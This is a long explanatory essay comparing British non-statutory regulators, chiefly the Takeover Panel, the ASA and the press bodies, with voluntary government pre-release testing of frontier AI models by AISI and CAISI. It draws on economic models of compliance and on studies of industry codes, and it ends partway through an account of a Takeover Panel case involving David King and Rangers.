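# When voluntary oversight of frontier AI developers survives and when it collapses: lessons from UK regulators without statutory powers

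## Regulation without statute, and the four arrangements compared

A non-statutory regulator sets or applies rules for an industry without powers given to it by an Act of Parliament. For long stretches since the Second World War, Britain has left the press, company takeovers and non-broadcast advertising to such regulators. Firms kept obeying some of them without a legal duty to do so, but others lost their standing and the industry replaced them. Their history is relevant to a much newer arrangement, in which frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, agree to let government institutes test a model before its release. The two main ones are Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and, in the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

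AISI and CAISI differ substantially from the takeover, advertising and press bodies, which were created or funded by the industries they regulate and judge conduct against written rules. AISI and CAISI are parts of the state. They ask for access to a product and issue findings about it, and the developer decides what to do next.

### What the terms mean

The usual British terms for types of regulation come from *Identifying appropriate regulatory solutions* (2008), a statement by Ofcom, the statutory regulator for broadcasting and telecommunications. It defines self-regulation as a scheme that an industry runs collectively, without formal government oversight. Under co-regulation, industry and public authorities share the work, and the authorities usually keep some legal powers in reserve. Under statutory regulation, the law or a public authority sets the rules, and public authorities enforce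 them. A public authority with reserve powers is a legal backstop, to which a non-statutory regulator can refer a firm that refuses to comply.

In his 2012 report on the press, Lord Justice Leveson rejected a binary choice between self-regulation and statute and described a continuum from no regulation to full statutory control. The scheme for posters and newspaper adverts combines the two. It is a standard example of self-regulation, but it has had an explicit legal backstop since 1988, and Ofcom's definition of self-regulation excludes such backstops. It is more useful to define self-regulation loosely, as regulation in which the industry writes, pays for or runs the rules that bind it, with or without a public authority behind them.

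The term has a second, more important ambiguity, which Sir John Donaldson identified in the leading judgment in the Court of Appeal's *R v Panel on Takeovers and Mergers ex parte Datafin plc* (1987). Self-regulation can mean that people restrain themselves because they think it right or in their own long-term interest. It can also mean that a group uses its collective power to force both members and outsiders to follow a code it has devised. Donaldson put the Takeover Panel in this coercive category, which is the only kind of self-regulation that can bind a firm that never agreed to the rules.

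Suppose a shop claims on its website that its mattress cures back pain, and a customer complains to the Advertising Standards Authority (ASA). The ASA investigates, applies a code that the advertising industry wrote, and rules that the shop must change or withdraw the claim. Most advertisers do as the ASA asks, according to the ASA's *Self-regulation and co-regulation*. If the shop persistently refuses, the ASA's legal backstop is to refer it to Trading Standards, the local-authority service that enforces consumer law. If the shop had made the same claim on television, the ASA would still have handled the complaint, but through co-regulation, acting under contract from Ofcom, which keeps overall legal responsibility for broadcast advertising.

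### Who regulates whom

A takeover is an offer to a company's shareholders to buy control of it. The Takeover Panel regulates such offers for certain companies with registered offices in the UK, the Channel Islands or the Isle of Man. Its Code is mainly meant to ensure that shareholders in the target company are treated fairly and equally, and they decide whether the deal is a good one. The Panel has supervised takeovers since 1968, and in 1986 it was still an unincorporated association with about twelve members. Bodies representing bankers, insurers, accountants and other City interests appointed most of them, and the Bank of England appointed the chairman and deputy chairman. Donaldson observed that the Panel worked "without visible means of legal support", though the City could shut an offender out of the securities markets.

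Advertising self-regulation covers advertisers in print, on posters and online. According to the ASA's own history, the industry wrote its first code in 1961 and set up the ASA a year later to supervise the new system. The Molony Committee, an official inquiry into consumer protection, had meanwhile decided against an American-style statutory regulator, on condition that the voluntary scheme worked. A levy of 0.1% on the cost of advertising space has funded the scheme since 1974. A separate finance board collects the money, so the ASA does not have to ask the firms it judges for funds.

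The first regulator of newspapers and magazines, the General Council of the Press, began in 1953 and became the Press Council ten years later. The Press Complaints Commission followed in 1991. The Independent Press Standards Organisation (IPSO) took over in September 2014 and kept the Editors' Code of Practice at the centre of its work, according to the Editors' Code of Practice Committee's *History of the Code*. The historian Tom O'Malley attributes the repeated failures mainly to funding and control by proprietors, who were reluctant to enforce standards.

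AI model testing is the newest of the four arrangements. The UK government founded the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI) in 2025, according to the OECD's *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026). AISI has belonged to the Cabinet Office since a Whitehall reorganisation in July 2026, according to the Institute of Directors' *After DSIT where does UK tech policy go from here*. Its best-known work is pre-deployment testing, in which an outside body examines an AI model before the developer releases it.

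CAISI does similar work within the US Commerce Department. The first American agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, date from August 2024, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI*. When three more companies signed in May 2026, CAISI had completed over 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, published by its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). By November 2026 CAISI had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, the name used in PBS News' *AP sources* (2026).

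The UK tester was set up seventy years after the oldest of the British regulators. Parliament decided in 2006, between those two dates, to give the Panel legal powers, as the *Companies Act 2006 Explanatory Notes* describe.

| Year | Field | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1953 | Press | General Council of the Press begins | O'Malley |
| 1961–62 | Advertising | Industry writes a code, then sets up the ASA | ASA |
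| 1968 | Takeovers | Panel starts to supervise takeovers under a non-statutory Code | *Companies Act 2006 Explanatory Notes* |
| 1974 | Advertising | Levy of 0.1% begins | ASA |
| 1986 | Takeovers | Judges rule that courts can review the Panel's decisions | Court of Appeal |
| 1988 | Advertising | ASA gains a legal backstop, the Office of Fair Trading | ASA |
| 1991 | Press | Press Complaints Commission takes over from the Press Council | Editors' Code of Practice Committee |
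| 2004 | Advertising | Ofcom contracts out broadcast advertising to the ASA | ASA |
| 2006 | Takeovers | Parliament gives the Panel statutory powers | *Companies Act 2006 Explanatory Notes* |
| 2013 | Advertising | Trading Standards becomes the legal backstop | ASA |
| 2014 | Press | IPSO takes over from the Press Complaints Commission | Editors' Code of Practice Committee |
| 2023 | AI testing | UK government founds AISI | OECD |
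| 2024 | AI testing | Anthropic and OpenAI sign the first US agreements | MeriTalk |
| 2026 | AI testing | Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI sign new agreements with CAISI | NIST |

### Four outcomes that "survival" blurs

Asking whether a non-statutory regulator survived conflates at least four outcomes. In *continued compliance*, firms keep obeying the same body and no statute takes over its work. In *statutory adoption*, Parliament gives legal powers to a body that the industry still respects. In *voluntary replacement*, the body loses its authority and another non-statutory body replaces it. In *statutory replacement*, a regulator created by law replaces the industry's own body.

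Advertising outside broadcasting comes closest to continued compliance. The ASA has applied the industry's code since 1962, although for most of that time it has been able to call on a public authority. In broadcasting, a statutory regulator relied on the ASA instead, handing it the daily work of regulating advertising.

Parliament gave the Panel a statutory basis because the European Union's Takeovers Directive required one, and the *Explanatory Notes* mention no failure that needed a remedy. The 2006 Act let the Panel make binding rules, demand documents, impose sanctions and enforce its rulings through the courts. It also left the Panel "considerable autonomy" over its own constitution and appointments. Several provisions protect it from litigation. Parties must take a dispute through the Panel's own committee and appeal board before they go to court, and nobody can undo a completed deal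 on the ground that it broke the Panel's rules. Lawmakers who distrusted the Panel would have had little reason to protect it in this way. Donaldson called its respectability "beyond question" in 1986, which is good evidence of its standing then but weaker evidence for 2006. The Panel has had statutory powers since 2006, so only its earlier record shows what a regulator can achieve without them.

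The press industry twice replaced one voluntary regulator with another. The Press Complaints Commission succeeded the Press Council, and IPSO succeeded the Press Complaints Commission after the Leveson Inquiry. Jiang (2025), in *Press Self-Regulatory System in the UK*, counts over seventy years of self-regulation but also finds a "cyclical pattern" of failing bodies, which Jiang attributes to the industry's resistance to reform. Self-regulation survived in the sense that the industry avoided state regulation, although no single regulator kept its authority.

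Statutory regulation has not replaced the existing arrangements in any of the three fields. Ofcom's 2008 statement allows for it in principle, where regulation is necessary and neither self-regulation nor co-regulation would be adequate.

All four outcomes are conceivable for AI testing. Parliament could give AISI a legal right to see models. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists the lack of such powers among ten gaps in British AI safety policy. Or the state could create a separate regulator with power to compel access, as the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, proposed in July 2026, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). A fifth possibility, which has no close British precedent, is that AISI stays open, well staffed and well regarded, but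 developers stop giving it models. Something like this happened for 17 days in the autumn of 2026, after the White House asked developers to hold new models back from AISI (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, 2026).

### An industry's own regulator and a state tester admitted by consent

By the definition above, AISI is not a non-statutory regulator, because it neither sets rules nor applies them. From the start, in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), ministers described the institute as "not a regulator", said it did not aim to certify any system as safe, and gave it no responsibility for release decisions. Like the Panel of 1968 and the ASA of 1962, however, it needed the cooperation of firms that it had no legal power to compel.

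An industry's own regulator needs money and recognition from the firms it oversees, and can weaken if they withhold either. A state tester has a public budget, so developers cannot cut off its funding, but it has nothing to examine unless they give it access. Unlike the older bodies, it also answers to ministers, who can move it, rename it or change what it looks for. The worry for the ASA or IPSO is independence from the industry, but a state tester also has to worry about independence from the government. In November 2026 the Associated Press reported that staff at the American centre had been asked to report informally to a White House office, and the headline on PBS News referred to concerns about independence.

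The contrast is only partial, because the older bodies were never wholly private. The Bank of England, a public institution, chose the Panel's chairman. In 1986 the Court of Appeal concluded that the Panel, although it claimed to rest on consent, was part of a governmental framework for regulating the City and drew support from statutory powers that other bodies held. The advertising scheme was free early on because an official committee had agreed to wait and see.

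"Compliance" also means something different in each field. A bidder complies by following the Code during the bid and accepting the Panel's rulings as they come. Timing matters because a ruling in the middle of a bid can settle who wins, so judges decided in 1986 that courts should normally review the Panel's decisions only afterwards. An advertiser complies by keeping to the code or, after an adverse ruling, by changing or withdrawing the advert. The ASA reports that its own surveys regularly find more than 97% of adverts in line with the rules, but this figure doesn't show how an advertiser determined not to comply behaves. A newspaper publisher can follow the Editors' Code without belonging to the regulator that enforces it, so membership and compliance with the code have to be assessed separately.

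A frontier developer can comply at several levels. The first is giving testers the model before release. The second is giving them enough to make the test informative. AISI's researchers do not learn how the leading models are trained, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). The third is acting on what the testers find, which NIST, in the US, describes as "voluntary product improvements". The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee warned in November 2026 that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee early access, disclosure of incidents, or action when the public assessment of a model's safety differs from the company's own.

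A developer could therefore give AISI every model it builds, ignore every finding, and break no rule. AISI keeps much of its research private, so the public often cannot tell what the testers found or whether the developer fixed it, whereas anyone can check whether a shop has taken down its claim about the mattress.

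## Why a firm obeys a regulator that has no legal power

A firm with no legal duty to cooperate with a regulator can still lose money by refusing. Its insurer may drop it, or Parliament may pass a law that costs it more than the voluntary rules did. In a simple model, the firm compares these losses with the cost of complying. The model leaves out conscience, which certainly motivates some managers, but it shows what has to sustain a voluntary regime when conscience is not enough.

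### The choice in a single year

The firm takes part when

c − b ≤ pL + qS

The left side is the net cost of complying, and the right side is the expected cost of refusing. Suppose a chemical company is deciding whether to join a voluntary safety scheme.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| c | Cost of complying | £5m |
| b | Direct benefit of complying, such as fewer accidents | £2m |
| p | Chance that others penalise a refusal | 20% |
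| L | Loss to the firm if they do | £12m |
| q | Added chance that refusal brings legislation | 2 percentage points |
| S | What the legislation would cost the firm | £50m |

Complying costs the company a net £3m. Refusing has an expected cost of £3.4m (£2.4m from penalties and £1m from legislation), so the company joins. If p drops to 10%, the expected cost of refusing falls to £2.2m and the company stays out, even though the scheme has not changed.

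The penalty L often comes from a gatekeeper, a third party such as a bank, publisher or cloud provider that can refuse services the firm needs. For a frontier developer, c would include staff time and any delay to a release.

The threat of legislation is weaker than it looks, because a firm counts only its own share of the damage. In an industry of 100 such companies, one refusal costs them £100m in expected legislation, but the refusing firm bears only £1m of that and saves the £3m it would have spent on obeying. Each company would therefore prefer to refuse while the others obey and prevent legislation. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, draw on the economist Mancur Olson's argument that large groups need sanctions to overcome this temptation. A very large firm such as DuPont may join a voluntary scheme anyway, because it bears much of any damage to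 the industry's reputation.

A firm can also join without doing the work. It then keeps part of b, bears little of c, and suffers L only if somebody finds out. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) lists this "moral hazard" among the standard problems of self-regulation, alongside free riding and "adverse selection", in which the worst performers join to hide among the better ones.

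### When the choice repeats

Firms usually face the choice repeatedly, so a firm that cheats today can lose the others' cooperation later. Let C be a firm's yearly payoff while everyone cooperates, D its payoff in the one year when it alone defects, and P its yearly payoff after the arrangement has broken down, where D > C > P. The weight a firm puts on the future, δ, lies between 0 and 1. At δ = 0.9, £10 next year counts as £9 now. A firm that expects to leave the business soon has a low δ.

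If one defection ends cooperation for good, the condition follows in three lines:

1. Cooperating for ever is worth C + δC + δ²C + … = C/(1 − δ).
2. Defecting now is worth D + δP + δ²P + … = D + δP/(1 − δ).
3. The first is at least as large as the second when C ≥ D − δ(D − P), which rearranges to **δ ≥ (D − C)/(D − P)**.

With C = 10, D = 16 and P = 4, the threshold is 6/12, or 0.5. If the payoff from defecting rises to D = 34, perhaps because a rival is about to capture the market, the threshold becomes 24/30, or 0.8. A firm with δ = 0.7 would keep the rules in the first case and break them in the second, although its patience and its payoff from cooperating have not changed. A regime can therefore work for years and then fail when the payoff from defecting rises.

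A firm has more reason to cooperate if the end of the voluntary regime would bring a harsh statute. If that lowers P to −20, the threshold with D = 34 drops to 24/54, about 0.44, and the same firm cooperates again.

All this assumes that the others notice a defection and respond. If nobody looks, the firm can collect D every year.

### Responsible Care, a code without penalties

In December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed between 3,000 and 10,000 people. American chemical companies that had nothing to do with the plant came under suspicion too. In October 1989 their trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, created a programme called Responsible Care and required all its members to adopt it.

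The programme had six codes with more than 100 management practices. Firms had to keep reducing their waste, for example, but the codes didn't specify by how much. Each firm assessed its own progress once a year and its chief executive signed the result. No outsider had to check it. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". When King and Lenox wrote, the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

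King and Lenox asked whether members cleaned up faster than other firms. They used the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal register to which factories must report their emissions, and followed 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each facility's emissions with those expected for its size and line of business.

Firms that polluted more than others in their sector were more likely to join, as were large and well-known firms. Members then improved no faster than non-members. In the simpler models they improved more slowly, but the difference lost statistical significance once King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms. This stricter test is limited because it relies only on firms that joined or left during the period. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully, which would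 make them look dirtier than they were. The evidence that the programme did not speed up improvement is therefore stronger than the evidence that it slowed improvement down.

Later work on pollution was less favourable to Responsible Care. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, studied 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001. Because firms choose whether to join, they tried to correct for self-selection, partly by using membership of the association before the programme existed. They estimate that the programme raised toxicity-weighted pollution at members' plants by 15.9% relative to comparable plants, at a time when the average plant was cutting its pollution by 4% a year.

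The same two economists found the opposite for accidents. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013), Finger and Gamper-Rabindran estimate that membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants a year, a fall of 69%. A different statistical method gave only 0.66, so the size of the effect is quite uncertain. Under the model, the results may differ because an explosion wrecks the firm's own plant and gets into the newspapers, which makes both the benefit of prevention and the chance of a penalty large. Routine emissions harm the polluter much less. A code with no penalties may be enough to help firms do what already benefits them.

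The chemical industry argued that its critics were out of date because a new management system had replaced the old codes and a new security programme included third-party verification (Duke Chronicle, *Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002). From 2005 Responsible Care required all members to obtain outside certification. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared 821 plants between 1996 and 2010 and found no discernible effect of certification on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 facilities over the same years.

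Neither result rules out a small improvement. The Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* reports that King has since cited a federal report crediting the research with Lenox for helping Responsible Care "achieve its promise", but the certification studies offer little support for that optimistic view. An auditor makes it more likely that a breach will be discovered, but this changes the firm's calculation only if a penalty follows, and these studies did not test the effect of penalties.

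### A reputation held in common

Although the programme did so little about pollution, it seems to have protected firms from each other's accidents. Barnett and King (2008), in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, measured this with share prices. For 92 chemical accidents between 1980 and 2000, excluding Bhopal, they calculated how far the shares of 735 firms with chemical operations departed from their expected value over the next five days.

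Before Bhopal, an average accident at one firm lowered the share prices of other firms with plants in the same line of business by about 0.3%. Between Bhopal and the launch of Responsible Care, the average fall was about 1.1%, and after the launch it was negligible. Barnett and King checked whether the fall had shrunk because investors forgot Bhopal and found no sign of that, but a study of one industry over one sequence of events can't exclude every other cause.

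The benefit came from calmer reactions to accidents at member firms, and non-members shared it. This is a problem for the regime because a hold-out, meaning a firm that refuses to join or later leaves, got the same protection without the expense. Jennifer Nash, writing on trade-association codes, likewise notes that firms can enjoy many of an association's collective benefits, such as its lobbying, without joining.

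Barnett and King attributed the calmer reactions to information. Members gave thousands of plant tours and coordinated their response when something went wrong. King and Lenox had already offered a less flattering explanation, that an association protects its members by "working to influence perception rather than the problem itself". Together, the fall in accidents and the pollution figures suggest that members' conduct justified some of the reassurance but not all of it.

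### INPO and the nuclear operators

American nuclear operators depended on one another even more heavily. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, they set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect their plants. Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) is the classic account of INPO, and Barnett and King quote the founding chairman's explanation from it: "Each licensee is a hostage of each other licensee."

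INPO sends about 20 people, many of them borrowed from other utilities, to each site roughly every two years and then grades the plant. According to the US government's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report*, the industry oversees INPO but also gave it ample authority to press individual members to change. Executives involved with INPO told Claims Journal (2010) that it focuses on sharing safety know-how and on criticism by peers. A presentation by James Ellis, who headed INPO, lists numerical grades, confidentiality, industry pressure and insurance rates among the things that hold members to account.

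Insurance may be the most important of these. Jack Devanney, a commentator on nuclear power, argues that US liability law in effect makes nuclear operators insure one another, and that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get cover. If he is right, a company that wants to run a nuclear plant has little choice but to join.

Peach Bottom, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, shows how much criticism by peers could achieve on its own. INPO's president, Zack Pate, described the history in a January 1988 letter, which John Austin (1988) of the Philadelphia Electric Company forwarded to the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). After an inspection in December 1984, INPO told the company's chief executive that the plant's performance was declining. A year later it gave the plant its lowest grade and called its standards "unacceptably low". Managers drew up improvement plans,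 and the grade rose by one step in late 1986.

On 31 March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut, after reports that operators were sleeping on shift. Engineers whom the company had brought in from General Electric made the reports, after first trying to tell management. The shutdown cost Philadelphia Electric about $250m, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping*, which gives some idea of how large L can be. INPO inspected again that September and returned the plant to the lowest grade. Pate waited until after that inspection, in the 1988 letter, to ask the company to share INPO's findings with the plant's co-owners, senior NRC officials and the company's insurer. More than two years of private criticism had failed to fix the plant, and a regulator with legal powers had to close it.

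King and Lenox report Rees's judgement that INPO was nonetheless highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents. They also list three things that set it apart from Responsible Care: fewer companies, less competition between them, and the NRC as a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". All three fit the model. Members of a small group notice a breach, and firms shielded from competition gain less by cutting corners, so D is small. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear power a leader in safety* counts only 26 utilities on 66 American sites and treats the difference from the oil industry as an obstacle to copying INPO there. Because INPO had all three advantages at once, comparing it with Responsible Care cannot show how much of its success was due to the NRC, and Peach Bottom is better evidence that the NRC mattered.

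### The shadow of hierarchy

Political scientists call the idea that voluntary rules work under a believable threat of law the "shadow of hierarchy". The threat raises q and S in the first formula and lowers P in the second. The Molony Committee's conditional reprieve put British advertisers under such a threat.

Héritier and Eckert (2008), in *New Modes of Governance in the Shadow of Hierarchy*, looked for this effect in European environmental policy. They found that the threat of legislation prompted industries to regulate themselves. Once the industries had averted legislation, however, the threat was weak while they carried out their promises, and their performance depended on market incentives. In the model, qS is large while ministers are deciding whether to legislate and small afterwards, when compliance depends on p, L and b.

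Threats can also backfire. The European Commission credibly threatened legislation to get firms in intermodal transport (moving goods by a combination of road, rail and water) to agree common rules. The threat seems to have made agreement harder. The firms' self-regulation failed, and the political process that followed ended in looser rules than before.

A more serious objection is that a voluntary scheme can keep out a law the public needs. The larger S is, the more a firm will pay for a scheme that prevents legislation, and S is often largest where a law would force the most change. Industry therefore often wants a voluntary scheme most where it is the poorest substitute for a law. American electric utilities, for example, opposed regulation of the toxic ash left by burning coal and offered a voluntary plan for handling it. The US Environmental Protection Agency held off on regulating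 the ash. In 2008 an earthen dam in Tennessee collapsed and released more than a billion gallons of coal ash.

The objection depends on what would have happened without the scheme. Political opposition had already stalled the coal-ash rules, so the plan may not have displaced any law, and a weak scheme is better than no regulation. A scheme does harm when legislators would have acted but decide they needn't because it exists. To avoid that mistake, they need to know whether the scheme works, and the industry has little reason to tell them. King and Lenox could check Responsible Care only because a federal law already required factories to report their emissions, and they warn that a similar study would be almost impossible in many industries.

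## The Takeover Panel: exclusion by the banks and brokers a bidder needs

Anyone who wants to buy a British public company needs help from the City of London, the capital's financial district. Brokers buy the shares, financial advisers run the offer, and a bank or adviser must confirm that the bidder can pay. The Takeover Panel could cut a bidder off from all of them. It did so only once before it gained legal powers in 2006, yet companies and their advisers nearly always obeyed it.

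### From the Notes of 1959 to the Code of 1968

Hostile bids, which the target company's directors oppose, first appeared in Britain in the 1950s. Some boards fought them in ways that left shareholders with nothing to decide. The Savoy Hotel's board put a prized asset, the Berkeley Hotel, beyond a bidder's reach, and British Aluminium's board issued shares to a friendly investor. Politicians and newspapers objected, some because they thought hostile bids improper and others because they thought boards should not override shareholders (Kershaw 2015, *Corporate Law and Self-Regulation*).

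In July 1959 the Bank of England, which then supervised the City largely by informal pressure, asked a group of financial firms to write a code of conduct. The merchant banks, which advised companies on deals, led the drafting through their trade association. The *Notes on the Amalgamation of British Businesses* were very vague. Shareholders were to have "adequate time (say three weeks)" to accept an offer, and everyone was to make "every effort" to avoid disturbing the market. Nobody was responsible for enforcing the Notes, and companies ignored them. In 1967 the board of Cook & Watts promised its preferred bidder a majority of the company's ordinary shares in exchange for one of the bidder's subsidiaries. Later that year the board of Metal Industries, facing a hostile bid, made a similar deal.

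The merchant banks would all gain in the long run from an orderly market with advisers at its centre, but any one of them could win its current deal by helping its client get around the *Notes*. The Bank of England ended this stalemate by calling the City together again. Representatives of four merchant banks did most of the drafting, and in 1968 the City had a more precise Code and a Panel to administer it. The trade associations also agreed to punish any member who acted for anyone the Panel had named as an offender.

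The Bank of England convened the efforts that produced both the 1959 and 1968 codes, the same trade association led the drafting, and neither code had a statute behind it. Only the 1968 code worked, which suggests that the difference came from what it added: clear rules, a body to apply them and an agreed penalty.

Political pressure had also grown in the meantime, so enforcement may not have been the only reason for compliance. Newspapers in 1967 warned of a British version of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American securities regulator. The prime minister, Harold Wilson, said in a speech that it was "for the City" to ensure that takeovers followed clear rules. Kershaw doubts that ministers would have legislated. Politicians, the press and the City all presumed that the City should solve the problem itself, and during the British Aluminium contest an earlier prime minister,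 Harold Macmillan, had thought it "a grave political error to interfere". The threat of legislation probably helped persuade the City to cooperate at first, but it does not explain the next four decades of compliance well.

### Who gained from the rules

Three of the Code's rules matter most. A bidder must treat shareholders equally. Anyone who reaches 30% of the votes, alone or with allies, must make a "mandatory offer" to buy everyone else's shares. Once a bid is imminent, the target's directors may not do anything to frustrate it unless their shareholders agree.

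All of these favour shareholders over directors. *Who Writes the Rules for Hostile Takeovers, and Why* (Armour and Skeel, 2006) draws on interviews with Panel members and newspapers going back to the 1950s. It concludes that the rules largely followed the interests of institutional investors, such as pension funds and insurers. Corporate managers were badly organised and had little say. In the United States, judges made much of the law on takeovers by deciding cases, and directors were better placed than shareholders to fight those cases. American law therefore favoured directors more than the British rules did.

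Kershaw agrees that institutional investors mattered but thinks the merchant banks were in charge. He describes the institutions as interested observers of the drafting. In July 1967 *The Times* was still suggesting that they form a committee to protect their common interests, and some had accepted better prices than small shareholders got, in apparent breach of the *Notes*. The banks benefited more directly because the Code created work for them, an arrangement Kershaw calls "bribing the quarterback". Financial advisers must confirm that a cash bidder has the money, certify profit forecasts and help decide when to announce a possible offer. Clients also began asking their bankers how the Panel would rule.

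The records of who drafted the Code support Kershaw's account. But if bankers wrote it, its strong bias towards shareholders needs explaining, since bankers earn fees from both sides. Kershaw argues that British company law already favoured shareholders. Armour and Skeel disagree, finding that English judges before the Code were about as friendly to managers as American ones. If they are right, existing law explains less of the Code's bias, and the institutions' influence may explain more.

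This dispute matters less than it might seem for the Panel's survival, because both the banks and the big investors were better off with the Code. A company director who disliked it could hardly fight or launch a bid without them.

### How the Panel settled a dispute

The Panel's Executive handles its daily work, with a small permanent staff and people on loan from banks, law firms and other City businesses. Kershaw reports that the Executive assigns every deal a case officer, who is supposed to be available at any hour. A party in any doubt about a rule must first consult the Executive and cannot rely on a lawyer's opinion instead. The Executive then rules on the question. A party that disagrees can ask the Panel's Hearings Committee to review the ruling, and can appeal from there to the independent Takeover Appeal Board.

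The contest for McCorquodale, a printing company, shows how fast this could go even when the loser resisted. Norton Opax made an offer dated 7 November 1986. A rival bidder, Datafin, complained to the Panel that Norton Opax was breaking the Code by acting in concert (coordinating with allies). The Panel dismissed the complaint on 24 November, so Norton Opax's offer became unconditional and could go through. The next day Datafin asked the High Court for permission to challenge the decision. The judge refused, and on the same day Datafin went to the Court of Appeal, which heard the whole case at once and dismissed it. The judges gave their reasons in early December, less than a month after the offer.

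A recent dispute took a similar time to resolve, without any judges. On 13 August 2025 the Executive ruled on whether the investment firm Third Point had to make a mandatory offer for a fund called Third Point Investors. On 1 September, the Takeover Panel's *Ruling of the Chairman of the Hearings Committee* (2025) rejected a request to review that decision, and nobody appealed. Most disputes do not get that far. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Takeover Panel Hearings Committee chair rejects appeal against Panel Executive ruling*, the Committee did not meet in the year to March 2025. Hamilton's *The Takeover Panel 2024 / 2025 Annual Report and Accounts are published* reports that bidders made 57 firm offers that year.

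Speed mattered more than punishment, because a winning bidder fined two years later would still own the company, and the shares would have changed hands many times by then. A bidder who defies the Executive will also need its consent to something else within days. The Panel's barrister argued in the Datafin case that delay can itself be a tactic, because a losing party can go to court simply to create uncertainty.

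The Panel could also improvise. In 2000, two bidders were competing for the Welsh utility Hyder, and speculation was driving up its share price. The Panel told them to submit sealed bids outside the normal timetable, though the Code had no rule for this, according to Mukwiri's *The Myth of Tactical Litigation in UK Takeovers*. A judge who had to find a legal basis for each step might have struggled to do the same. Armour and Skeel say the British system is quicker, cheaper and more certain than litigation in Delaware, whose courts decide most American takeover disputes.

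Kershaw describes something close to surveillance by the Panel. In a takeover of the oil-services company Expro, the American firm Halliburton had said it would not bid unless a court rejected a rival's deal. The Panel sent a barrister to the court hearing, although the Panel had no part in the decision. Kershaw thinks the barrister was there to remind Halliburton not to hint at an offer. He admits that nobody has documented this culture systematically, so his claim that compliance with the Code is nearly total is an expert's impression.

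### Cold-shouldering

The Panel's mildest penalty is a private censure, and the next mildest is a public one. It can also withdraw an exemption or special status it has granted, or report an offender to another regulator or professional body (Takeover Panel, 2024). Under the most severe penalty, cold-shouldering, the Panel declares that a person is not likely to comply with the Code, and City firms must then refuse to act for that person in takeover business.

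In the early years, the trade associations and the Board of Trade, the government department that licensed some dealers, enforced this refusal. A firm that acted for an offender anyway could in theory lose its licence. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms, now enforces it. The FCA's *Statement on Takeover Panel cold-shouldering of David Cunningham King* explains that no firm it regulates can act for a person under this sanction on a transaction that the Code covers. In the earlier formula, p, the chance that others penalise the offender, is close to one, because each adviser would risk its own business by helping.

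The Code makes the advisers harder to do without. A cash offer must include a statement from a suitable third party that the bidder has the money, and the Panel decides who is suitable. A rich bidder therefore needs a respectable bank even if it does not need to borrow.

The Panel has rarely used this sanction, and first did so in 1992, over share purchases in Dundee Football Club. The next case came in 2010, after Brian Myerson, the ousted chief executive of Principle Capital Investment Trust, led an effort with two other men to buy enough shares to reverse the shareholder revolt against him (Patrick, *UK regulator bans 3 from deals for breaking rules*). In 2017 the Panel punished two men, Morton and Garner (National Law Review), for what Burges Salmon's *Takeover Code* (2017) describes as systematic lying to the Executive. The two most recent cases appear in the Takeover Panel's *Ruling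 of the Hearings Committee* (2019) and *Executive Statement on MWB Group Holdings plc* (2024).

| Year | Case | Length of exclusion | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 | Dundee Football Club | No time limit | Kershaw |
| 2010 | Principle Capital, three people | Three years each | Patrick |
| 2017 | Morton and Garner | Six years and two years | National Law Review |
| 2019 | David King, Rangers | Four years | Takeover Panel |
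| 2024 | MWB, ten people | One to five years | Takeover Panel |

Before 2024 only eight people had received the penalty in 56 years, according to The Star's *Takeover panel bans 10 from London mergers in rare sanctions* (2024). Four of the five cases came after the Panel had statutory powers. Kershaw warns that only an outsider would conclude from such figures that breaches go unpunished, because the Panel stops most of them during the bid. This argument is persuasive for breaches the Panel can see, but less so for secret alliances between shareholders, which are the subject of many of its investigations, according to PLC Magazine's *Takeover Panel sanctions* (2024).

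The Panel could also make a large company pay without excluding anyone. Guinness took over the drinks company Distillers in 1986. The Panel later found that share purchases during the bid had broken the Code, and it required Guinness to compensate former Distillers shareholders, although no statute gave it the power to do so. Guinness went to court, and judges rejected its challenge on 29 March 1988, according to the Court of Appeal's judgment in *R v Panel on Take-overs and Mergers, ex parte Guinness Plc*. Even if Guinness disagreed with the ruling, it had a reason to comply, because a company of its size would need the City's banks again.

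### David King, who did not need the City

In the last days of 2014 David King, a businessman based in South Africa, and three other men were buying shares in the company that owned Rangers, the Glasgow football club. One of them reminded King by email that reaching 30% between them would trigger a mandatory offer. King kept buying, and the group ended with 34.05%. He did not consult the Panel. When an official telephoned him a week later, he denied coordinating the purchases.

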